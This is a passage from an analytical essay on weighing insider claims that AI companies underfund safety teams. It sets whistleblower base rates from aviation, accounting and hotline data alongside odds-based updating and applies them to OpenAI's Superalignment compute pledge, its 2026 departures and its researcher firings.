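The same bias makes correct warnings easy to miss. In the invented example, 95 of the 100 organisations with real shortages had no disaster, so no inquiry vindicated their staff. In 1989 a congressional research office calculated that if each Shuttle flight had a 98 percent chance of success, NASA had an even chance of losing a Shuttle within 34 flights. The Shuttle then flew more than 80 times without a loss, so anyone who had issued that estimate as a warning would have looked foolish for years. Yet at 98 percent, a run that long had about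 a one in five chance of happening, so the estimate may well have been right.

Both Shuttle inquiries partly corrected for this by reporting hazards that played no part in the accidents. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident devoted a chapter to them, and the Columbia board described inspection problems at Kennedy Space Center under a similar heading. But both inquiries were still examining an agency that had just lost a spacecraft. A fairer test would be to pick projects at random, including successful ones, and check what their staff had complained about.

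### What carries over to AI companies

Recorded problems can fall because people have stopped recording them. Anyone who hadn't talked to the inspectors would have taken Kennedy's 20 rejections as a sign of superb work. If an AI company cuts its testers and then reports fewer dangerous behaviours in its models, outsiders need to know how many tests it ran and who decided what counted as a failure.

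Favourable reviews can also go out of date. The safety panel was probably honest in 1996, but the effects of losing experienced staff took years to appear. If an auditor approved an AI company's safety staffing one year, that would be weak evidence about the next, especially if the company was growing or reorganising quickly.

Much of the rest applies poorly to AI companies, because aircraft and spacecraft have better records. NASA had a list of required inspections, so the board could calculate that Kennedy Space Center had dropped more than 80 percent of them. AI companies have no agreed list of tests that every model must pass. The FAA also sees Boeing's audit results, whereas regulators have much less power over AI companies.

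Harm is also harder to trace at AI companies. Investigators could recover Challenger's booster and see where the joint had failed. If an AI safety team gets too few chips, it may miss a discovery, and no physical evidence will show what that discovery would have been. Demanding proof of harm before accepting that a safety team lacked resources would therefore be even less reasonable for AI companies than it was for NASA.

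The cause of the shortage may differ too. Congress and the White House limited NASA's budget, so its managers were dividing up money they hadn't chosen to cut. An AI company's leaders may also face a general shortage of chips, but they decide the safety team's share themselves.

The record of Kennedy's engine check is the most useful one to copy from these cases, because it shows what the staff asked for, how long they waited and why NASA refused. An AI company could log the same details for every test or batch of chips that its safety staff request. An outsider could then use the log to check a complaint like Leike's without waiting for a disaster.

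## Find how often such claims prove right

The base rate for a kind of claim is the share of such claims that prove right. Readers can use it to decide how much to believe a claim before looking at the evidence for it. Official inquiries can't supply a base rate, because they happen only after disasters.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often claims about safety resources at AI companies prove right. The nearest figures come from accounting fraud, company hotlines and aviation, and they range from under 10 percent to almost 90 percent.

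### Studies that begin with a known fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 securities lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They excluded foreign and smaller companies, suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million and a few other kinds of case, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, the media in 13 percent, auditors in 10 percent and the SEC in 7 percent.

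The 17 percent is the share of exposed frauds that employees exposed, not a measure of how often employees' accusations are accurate. The researchers removed the weak cases before they counted, so false accusations by employees would hardly ever appear in the sample.

The study is more useful for judging what it means when no insider complains. In about five out of six cases, someone other than an employee first exposed the fraud, although the researchers couldn't rule out a secret tip from an employee. A company can therefore have a serious problem that no insider has reported.

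Whistleblowers who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. These rewards are most common in health care, where employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in the same study, compared with 14 percent in other industries. According to the abstract of a 2007 draft, such rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. So a witness who stands to gain isn't necessarily less accurate, at least where a court will test the claim.

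Andrew Call, who also worked on the study of stock options and whistleblowing, compared enforcement cases with and without whistleblowers in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses 934 allegations of financial misconduct obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles American whistleblowers' complaints of retaliation. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were higher and guilty executives went to prison for longer. Compliance Week's *Study*, which describes an earlier draft, reports that penalties were 30 percent higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long.

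Whistleblowers may have strengthened these cases, or they may have been more willing to report the worst frauds. Either way, the researchers looked only at companies that regulators had acted against. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, the draft covered 1,133 such companies, and 145 of them (13 percent) had at least one whistleblower complaint. That share of known cases doesn't show how many of the 934 allegations were true.

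In 2010 Robert Bowen, Call and Shiva Rajgopal looked at what happened to companies after an allegation. The accused companies were more likely to face lawsuits and to correct their published accounts later. A correction is a fairly good sign that something was wrong, while a lawsuit may just follow the publicity. But "more likely" doesn't tell us how often accused companies made corrections. If allegations raised the chance of a correction from 5 to 10 percent, they would be informative, but 90 percent of the accused companies would still never correct anything.

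### What employers find when they investigate

Company hotline records come closer to covering every claim. NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, collected 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Investigators at the median organisation found 44 percent of allegations at least partly correct, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). This substantiation rate was 50 percent for people who gave their names and 34 percent for people who didn't.

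Investigators can't easily go back to an anonymous sender with questions, which probably explains part of the gap. At the median organisation, the senders of only 31 percent of anonymous reports ever returned to the system. Journalists have less of this problem because they usually know who their anonymous sources are and can call them again. The 34 percent may therefore be too low for people like those who spoke to Kahn about the Superalignment team.

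The subject of the allegation makes a bigger difference than whether the reporter gives a name. Employers substantiated 64 percent of health and safety allegations, 32 percent of those about discrimination and 16 percent of those about retaliation. An investigator can inspect a blocked fire exit, but has to infer why a manager moved someone to a worse job. The rates also vary from year to year, and the one for accounting and auditing fell from 61 to 46 percent in a single year. NAVEX has no separate category for understaffing.

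All these rates leave out reports with too little information to judge. Suppose an employer receives 100 reports, confirms 35, rejects 45 and has too little information to judge the other 20. Its substantiation rate will be 44 percent (35 out of 80), although it confirmed only 35 percent of the reports it received.

A larger problem is that the employer judges complaints about itself, and researchers can't easily correct for this. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used NAVEX data to analyse nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American companies. They weren't allowed to see what the employees had written, so they could count how often managers upheld a complaint but couldn't check whether the managers were right.

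Researchers found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, possibly because managers fixed the problems employees told them about. A company where nobody complains isn't necessarily in better shape than one with many reports.

### Secondhand reports and unhappy employees

The same two researchers reported in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that managers were 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. This seems to contradict the usual preference for eyewitnesses. The difference is relative, so if managers upheld 40 percent of firsthand reports, they would uphold about 59 percent of secondhand ones.

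They attribute this to people reporting their own petty grievances but rarely bothering to report somebody else's. Those who saw serious wrongdoing may also keep quiet because they took part in it. Still, people learn the details of an event better by seeing it than by hearing about it. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, the later journal version by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, also describes the result as a finding about what managers consider credible, which isn't quite the same as what is true.

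For AI companies, this suggests asking whether the speaker is describing their own team's shortage or another team's. A safety researcher who complains about the team's chips knows firsthand what the team gets but has something to gain. An engineer on a product team who says that the safety researchers never get chips has less to gain but may not know the amounts, so a reporter would want both accounts.

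*When Employees Speak Up*, a 2026 conference paper, examined 1,447 securities lawsuits from 2002 to 2022 and found 657 that used current or former employees as confidential witnesses. The researchers expected dissatisfied employees to be both more willing to testify and more attentive to signs of misreporting. Companies often dismiss critics as disgruntled. If the researchers are right, discontent is a reason to ask why someone is speaking but doesn't justify assuming that they are wrong.

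### Complaints to American regulators

The lowest and the highest rates both come from the FAA. The Seattle Times counted 728 whistleblower complaints to the agency between 2020 and 2023, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*. About 8.5 percent led to a finding that someone had broken the rules. The FAA dropped nearly 40 percent before the fact-finding stage, often because they contained too little information or repeated earlier allegations. About 14 percent of the rest led to a finding of a violation. The FAA disputes parts of the newspaper's account and says it investigates more complaints than the article claimed.

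The 8.5 percent is a poor guide to how often Boeing's employees were right. AVweb describes the complaints as being against Boeing, but Schweller (2025) writes in *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* that the newspaper studied the FAA's reports to Congress on whistleblower disclosures in general, after the allegations against Boeing led it to take up the subject.

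Complaints by the FAA's own staff offer a comparison. Federal employees can report wrongdoing to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that decides which disclosures to send to the relevant department for investigation. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the office had received 178 disclosures from FAA employees since 2007, including 89 about aviation safety. The office sent 44 cases to the Transportation Department, which substantiated all but five.

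The 39 substantiated cases are 89 percent of the cases the Special Counsel referred, but they are 22 percent of all the disclosures and, if all 39 concerned safety, 44 percent of the safety disclosures. Quoting "89 percent" as the accuracy of FAA whistleblowers ignores every disclosure that the Special Counsel didn't refer.

OSHA publishes outcomes for retaliation complaints. In fiscal years 2018 to 2023, it made 803 determinations under the main law that protects people who report financial misconduct. It found merit in 9, and another 156 were settled, so 21 percent ended well for the whistleblower. Of 484 aviation determinations, it found merit in 13, and 81 were settled, for a total of 19 percent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found a similar rate among whistleblower complaints that OSHA closed in fiscal 2007. It calculated that 21 percent had ended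 favourably, but thought the true figure might be 19.

These numbers reflect OSHA's decisions about whether an employer punished someone for speaking up, not whether what the person said was correct. An engineer may be right about a dangerous part and still lose the case because the company had another reason to dismiss them. OSHA's investigations have also had flaws. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* describes an audit covering the year to October 2009, in which about 80 percent of investigations failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements.

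| What the figure measures | Out of what | Who decided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA staff's disclosures that proved correct | 44 cases that the Special Counsel had selected | Transportation Department | 89% |
| Named hotline allegations that proved at least partly correct | Allegations with enough information to judge | The employer | 50% |
| Anonymous hotline allegations that proved at least partly correct | Allegations with enough information to judge | The employer | 34% |
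| Financial whistleblowers who won or settled a retaliation case | 803 determinations | OSHA, or both sides by agreement | 21% |
| Aviation whistleblowers who won or settled a retaliation case | 484 determinations | OSHA, or both sides by agreement | 19% |
| Complaints to the FAA that led to a violation | 728 complaints | FAA | 8.5% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what each body counts, so averaging the column would be wrong. A low figure doesn't mean the remaining complaints were false. A complaint can fail because the investigator lacked information or time, or because what the employee described was true but legal.

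### Why a shortage differs from a fraud

The last of these possibilities matters especially for claims about resources, because a company that gives its safety team very few chips usually breaks no law. A regulator that counted only violations would record almost none of these complaints as substantiated, even if every one was accurate.

A recent case at the FAA shows how hard such claims are to classify. One of the agency's medical officers alleged that the office reviewing pilots' medical certificates was understaffed, and that delays had let about 1,200 people who might be unfit to fly keep their certificates. The FAA found the safety allegations unsubstantiated. In May 2026 the Special Counsel told the president that this finding did not appear reasonable, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*. By then the FAA had increased its medical officers from 52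 to 78.

This would count as a failed complaint in the FAA's records, even though the agency had increased the staff by half. The two agencies disagreed about whether the delays made flying less safe, but there was much less to dispute in the figures. The FAA had planned to hire more than 1,500 air traffic controllers in both 2023 and 2024, all of whom needed medical certificates, and the office's staffing hadn't changed.

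We should also expect employees to make fewer honest mistakes about whether a team was short of resources than about fraud. People who falsify accounts hide it from their colleagues, so an honest employee may misread a few suspicious entries. Researchers who are waiting for chips know they don't have them, though they may be wrong about why.

Almost every team wants more resources than it gets. If nine teams out of ten would say they are short, a reader learns little from one team's complaint, even if it is accurate. An accusation of fraud is more informative, because most employees never make one.

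A shortage can also end before anyone investigates it, whereas falsified accounts stay false. A company can refuse its safety team chips in March and supply them in June, so an investigator who arrives in July may find a well-equipped team.

### Choosing a starting range

How often insiders prove right depends on what they allege, so it helps to establish the exact claim before choosing a base rate. The ranges below are judgements for a reader who knows only that an insider made the claim and hasn't yet considered the speaker's job, any documents or the company's reply.

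| Claim | Starting probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team didn't get all the resources it asked for | About 90 percent or more | Chips are scarce, and few teams get everything they want |
| The safety team got much less than the company had promised, or than comparable teams got | Between a third and two-thirds | Similar to the hotline rates for anonymous, named and safety reports |
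| The company spends too little on safety for the danger it creates | None from these studies | The answer depends on how dangerous the models are |

Most accusations of starving safety teams belong in the middle row. The row's lower end is close to the 34 percent for anonymous hotline reports, and its upper end is close to the 64 percent for health and safety. Both FAA figures are poor anchors, the 8.5 percent because it counts violations and the 89 percent because the Special Counsel had already picked out the promising cases.

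There are reasons to start above or below this range. Insiders who speak publicly risk more than someone who fills in a hotline form, and a good reporter will have discarded some weak claims, which might justify starting above two-thirds. But reporters also prefer dramatic claims, and many employees lack the information to compare one team's share with another's.

Facebook's leaked papers make a small check possible. Of the six resource claims examined earlier, three held up at least in part, one didn't and two are unresolved, so the final share that holds up will be between 50 and 83 percent. Six claims about one company prove little, and these became well known partly because documents supported them. The same is true of the confirmed shortages at NASA and Boeing.

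A reader who starts at 50 percent because named reports prove right more often than anonymous ones has already counted the speaker's name, and shouldn't raise the figure for it again.

Researchers could replace these guesses with a base rate for AI companies. They would need to list every public claim about safety resources made in, say, 2026, write down in advance what would count as confirmation, and check each claim two years later, counting unresolved ones separately. California's annual summaries of whistleblower reports could help if the Attorney General says how many reports proved correct as well as how many the office received.

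## Combine the evidence into a judgement

A reader can start from a base rate, such as 50 percent for a claim that a safety team got much less than its company had promised. The reader then has to decide how far each complaint, leak and company reply should move that figure, and using odds makes the arithmetic easy.

### How to update with odds

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50 percent equals odds of 1 to 1, 75 percent equals 3 to 1, and 90 percent equals 9 to 1. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 3 to 1 give 3/4.

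The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the leaders of 200 safety teams resign, and 100 of those teams were badly short of chips. If 30 leaders of the short teams complain in public about chips, and 10 leaders of the other teams do too, a complaint is three times as likely from a short team, which gives it a ratio of 3. Of the 40 complaints, 30 come from short teams, so hearing one raises the probability of a shortage from 50 to 75 percent, and the odds from 1:1 to 3:1.

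How far a piece of evidence should move the odds depends on the ratio of its probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. People often consider only the first probability. An angry resignation letter fits the claim that a safety team is starved of chips very well, but if the writer would have sent nearly the same letter from a team with plenty, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly move. Evidence that is more probable if the claim is false has a ratio below 1 and lowers the odds.

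Each ratio should also reflect only what that piece of evidence adds to what has already been counted. A second witness who just repeats what the first said gets a ratio of 1, however honest they are.

Nobody has measured these ratios for claims about AI companies, so all those below are illustrative guesses. They are useful mainly for showing which assumptions an answer depends on.

### Did the Superalignment team get far less than 20 percent?

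Here, "far less" means less than half, so the claim is that the team never had as much as 10 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. What OpenAI had promised is a separate question.

| Evidence | Illustrative ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Leike's public complaint | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| *Fortune*'s sources, together | 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
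| *The New Yorker*'s sources, together | 2 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| OpenAI's replies | 1.5 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

Leike knew what his team received but gave no figure. The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn said the team never got close to 20 percent. Together they count for only 3, because colleagues can share mistakes and grievances.

*The New Yorker*'s four sources get a lower ratio because some of them may have already spoken to Kahn. They also used a different total: in the passage thezvi quotes, the team had 1 to 2 percent of "the company's compute", not of the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI was running three times the July 2023 amount, 2 percent of the new total would be 6 percent of the old one. Its compute would have had to grow fivefold for 2 percent to reach the 10 percent line, so the figure still supports the claim.

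OpenAI's replies get a ratio of 1.5 because, if the team had received most of its share of compute, the company could have ended the argument by publishing one figure from its logs. Jason Kwon gave no figure for the team in his reply to the US Senate letter. The ratio is low because AI companies keep compute figures secret even when publishing them would help.

Some evidence gets a ratio of 1. Quartz repeated what Kahn's sources had said, so its report doesn't count as another witness. The team's December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one also gets a ratio of 1, because the team could have done that work with either 2 or 20 percent of the compute, although one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

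### Why eleven voices aren't eleven witnesses

A reader who counts Leike, the six sources and the four sources as eleven witnesses, gives each a ratio of 3 and multiplies gets 3^11, or 177,147 to 1. At those odds, only about one in 177,000 equally well-supported claims would be false, and no journalist or court is that reliable.

Treating the accounts of people who worked together as independent can overstate the evidence, because they may share the same mistake. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is still a 10 percent chance that the whole team believed it, perhaps because someone misread a budget. All of them would then sincerely tell reporters the same thing. Their combined likelihood ratio therefore can't be more than 10, however many of them a reporter finds.

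The most cautious approach is to assume that everything the eleven said came from one origin and count it once. That gives odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent. This is probably too cautious, because the two groups of sources gave different details.

| Starting probability | Main case (ratio of 27) | Cautious case (ratio of 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 33% |
| 33% | 93% | 69% |
| 50% | 96% | 82% |
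| 67% | 98% | 90% |

The claim remains more likely than not for any reader who starts with a probability between one-third and two-thirds. A reader would doubt it only if they started out thinking such claims are nearly always wrong and also treated all the testimony as a single source. A reasonable single figure is about 90 percent, which comes from doubling the cautious odds to allow for those differences.

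A good record could still overturn this conclusion. If an outside auditor found logs showing that the team had 15 percent, and that finding were 100 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, the odds that the claim is true would drop from 27:1 to 0.27:1, a probability of about 21 percent.

### Did OpenAI break its pledge?

Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on what the wording meant. The pledge was for a problem rather than for one team, and it ran for four years, so we can't simply put the probability that OpenAI broke it at 90 percent.

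| What OpenAI promised | Had it broken the promise by December 2026? | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute in every year, for superintelligence alignment | Yes, if the team got far less and no other team made up the difference | 81% |
| The equivalent of a fifth for one year, for the same purpose, at any time before July 2027 | Not yet, because the deadline hasn't passed | 0% |
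| A fifth for safety work across the company | Probably not, because work on current products would count | 10% |

The 81 percent is the 90 percent for the claim about the team multiplied by an assumed 90 percent chance that no other team made up the difference. Using 82 or 96 percent for the claim about the team gives 74 or 86 percent, while moving down one row of the table gives zero, so more testimony about chips can't settle this question. Averaging the three rows gives about 30 percent, but that figure doesn't apply to any promise OpenAI might have made.

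The wording of OpenAI's announcement counts heavily against the third row but doesn't decide between the first two. Leike told *The New Yorker* that the plan was "a pretty effective retention tool", and according to the magazine, the compute might be worth more than a billion dollars. If researchers stayed at OpenAI because they expected the generous version of the promise, the company benefited from that expectation. That is a good reason to criticise it for delivering so little, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise.

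### Do the 2026 resignations show starved safety teams?

News stories about neglected safety often list the people who left AI companies in 2026. To see how much those departures prove, we can take the claim that OpenAI gave its safety teams much less that year than it had promised them or than it gave comparable teams, and start again at even odds.

KFGO reported three warnings from OpenAI in one week of February. A researcher quit over advertising in ChatGPT, the company fired an executive who had opposed AI erotica, and an engineer wrote of feeling an existential threat from AI. Someone who fears that advertisements will manipulate users would write the same essay however many chips the safety teams had. All three warnings get a ratio of 1, as does Jacob Coxon's statement, which was about the danger of the technology and the race to build it. David Robinson's remark that OpenAI's culture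 is broken might get 1.3, since a company with a bad safety culture is somewhat more likely to underfund safety work.

Departures without a public complaint are harder to score. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the exits of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam. It also cites a *Wired* report of a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams. People leave during reorganisations for many reasons, and OpenAI argues, according to The Next Web, that safety work belongs inside its research organisation. Together these exits might get a score of 1.2.

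Multiplying 1.3 by 1.2 gives 1.56 to 1, or 61 percent. A reader who starts at a third ends at 44 percent, and one who starts at two-thirds ends at 76 percent. The evidence is so weak that these readers still disagree almost as much as they did before they looked at it.

Multiplying many small ratios can also produce false confidence. If a reader gave ten departures a ratio of 1.2 each, the odds would reach about 6 to 1, or 86 percent, even if nobody had mentioned chips, staff or testing time. Departures that share a cause, such as one reorganisation, should count once.

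A less famous report is more relevant than any of the resignations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to Sam Altman from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers added that OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter.

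Giving this report a ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 61 percent to 76 percent. The report would count only once, because the lawmakers and Constantin were both repeating the newspaper's account. It is also better evidence that the safety team had too little time for testing than that it had too few chips.

### Were the October 2026 firings retaliation?

An employee can break a rule and still be a victim of retaliation if the company would have overlooked the same conduct by somebody less troublesome. The claim to judge is therefore that OpenAI would not have fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for the same conduct if they hadn't been raising safety concerns or working with outside safety groups.

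Some of the evidence favours the company. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. A leaker would probably use that setting, but so would many people who just care about privacy. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

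Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, and that it fired the researchers after one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company that has just found a suspected spy is more likely to punish any breach of secrecy harshly, whoever commits it.

Other evidence favours the researchers. ABC News carried a report that METR had published its detailed findings on the Hugging Face hack in late August, weeks before OpenAI fired the person whose job was to talk to METR. Forlini also noted that OpenAI gave no specific reasons for the firings.

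The next table gives ratios that three different readers might choose. A ratio above 1 favours retaliation.

| Evidence | Trusts OpenAI more | In between | Trusts the researchers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timing, and the researchers' outside safety work | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI named no specific violation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Disappearing messages | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The alleged bugging | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
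| Hundreds of staff signed the pacing letter and apparently kept their jobs | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All five multiplied | 0.29 | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| Result from even odds | 22% | 50% | 74% |
| Result from a 20% start | 7% | 20% | 42% |

The 20 percent start is a rough guide taken from OSHA's retaliation cases.

The results range from 7 to 74 percent, so the public record doesn't settle the question. The table also treats the three researchers as one case, although the answer could differ between them.

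Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Casar asked by letter what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and set a deadline of 13 November. Documented answers would be stronger evidence than all five rows of the table.

### A checklist for judging a claim

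1. Write the claim as one sentence that a record could prove wrong. Name the team, the resource, the total and the dates.
2. If the claim depends on what a promise meant, list the possible meanings and judge each one separately.
3. Choose starting odds and write them down before going through the evidence.
4. List all the evidence, including the company's replies and anything that helps the company.
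5. Cross out articles that only repeat another outlet's reporting.
6. Put people who may have learned the fact from the same person or document into one group, and give the group one ratio.
7. For each group, ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and then if it were false. Take into account what the speakers could know and what they were free to say.
8. Give a ratio of 1 to statements about other matters, however alarming they are.
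9. Check for bias by imagining the same evidence from the other side. An anonymous employee who praises the company should get about as much weight as one who attacks it.
10. Multiply the ratios, and turn the odds into a probability.
11. Repeat the calculation with lower and higher starting odds, and with all the testimony counted once. If reasonable choices give answers on both sides of 50 percent, call the claim open.
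12. Name the record that would change the answer, and who has it.

### How to word the result

A report should state what kind of evidence supports the claim and what evidence is missing, which "sources say" doesn't do. "Reportedly" is also too vague, since it could mean anything from 20 to 95 percent. Because none of the ratios are measurements, "96.4 percent" would be misleadingly precise, and "about 90 percent" is enough. The headline should be no more certain than the article.

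| Confidence | Suggested wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over 95%, usually with a record | State the fact and name the record | "Chip logs show that the company refused the team's request on 12 March." (invented) |
| 80% to 95% | "Very probably" | "OpenAI very probably gave its Superalignment team far less than 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Several anonymous sources say so, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures." |
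| 60% to 80% | "Some evidence suggests" | "Some evidence suggests that OpenAI rushed its tests in 2026. Two employees are said to have warned executives about poor monitoring." |
| 40% to 60%, or a range that crosses 50% | "It isn't clear whether" | "It isn't clear whether OpenAI fired the three researchers in retaliation. It hasn't said what information they mishandled." |
| 20% to 40% | "One person alleges, but" | "A former employee alleges that the company halved its safety team, but staff lists suggest smaller losses." (invented) |
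| Under 20% | "The evidence is against" | "The evidence is against the claim that the team had no chips, since it published large experiments that month." (invented) |
| Depends on a meaning | Answer for each meaning | "If OpenAI promised a fifth of its July 2023 compute every year, it very probably fell short. If it promised a total by July 2027, it still has time." |
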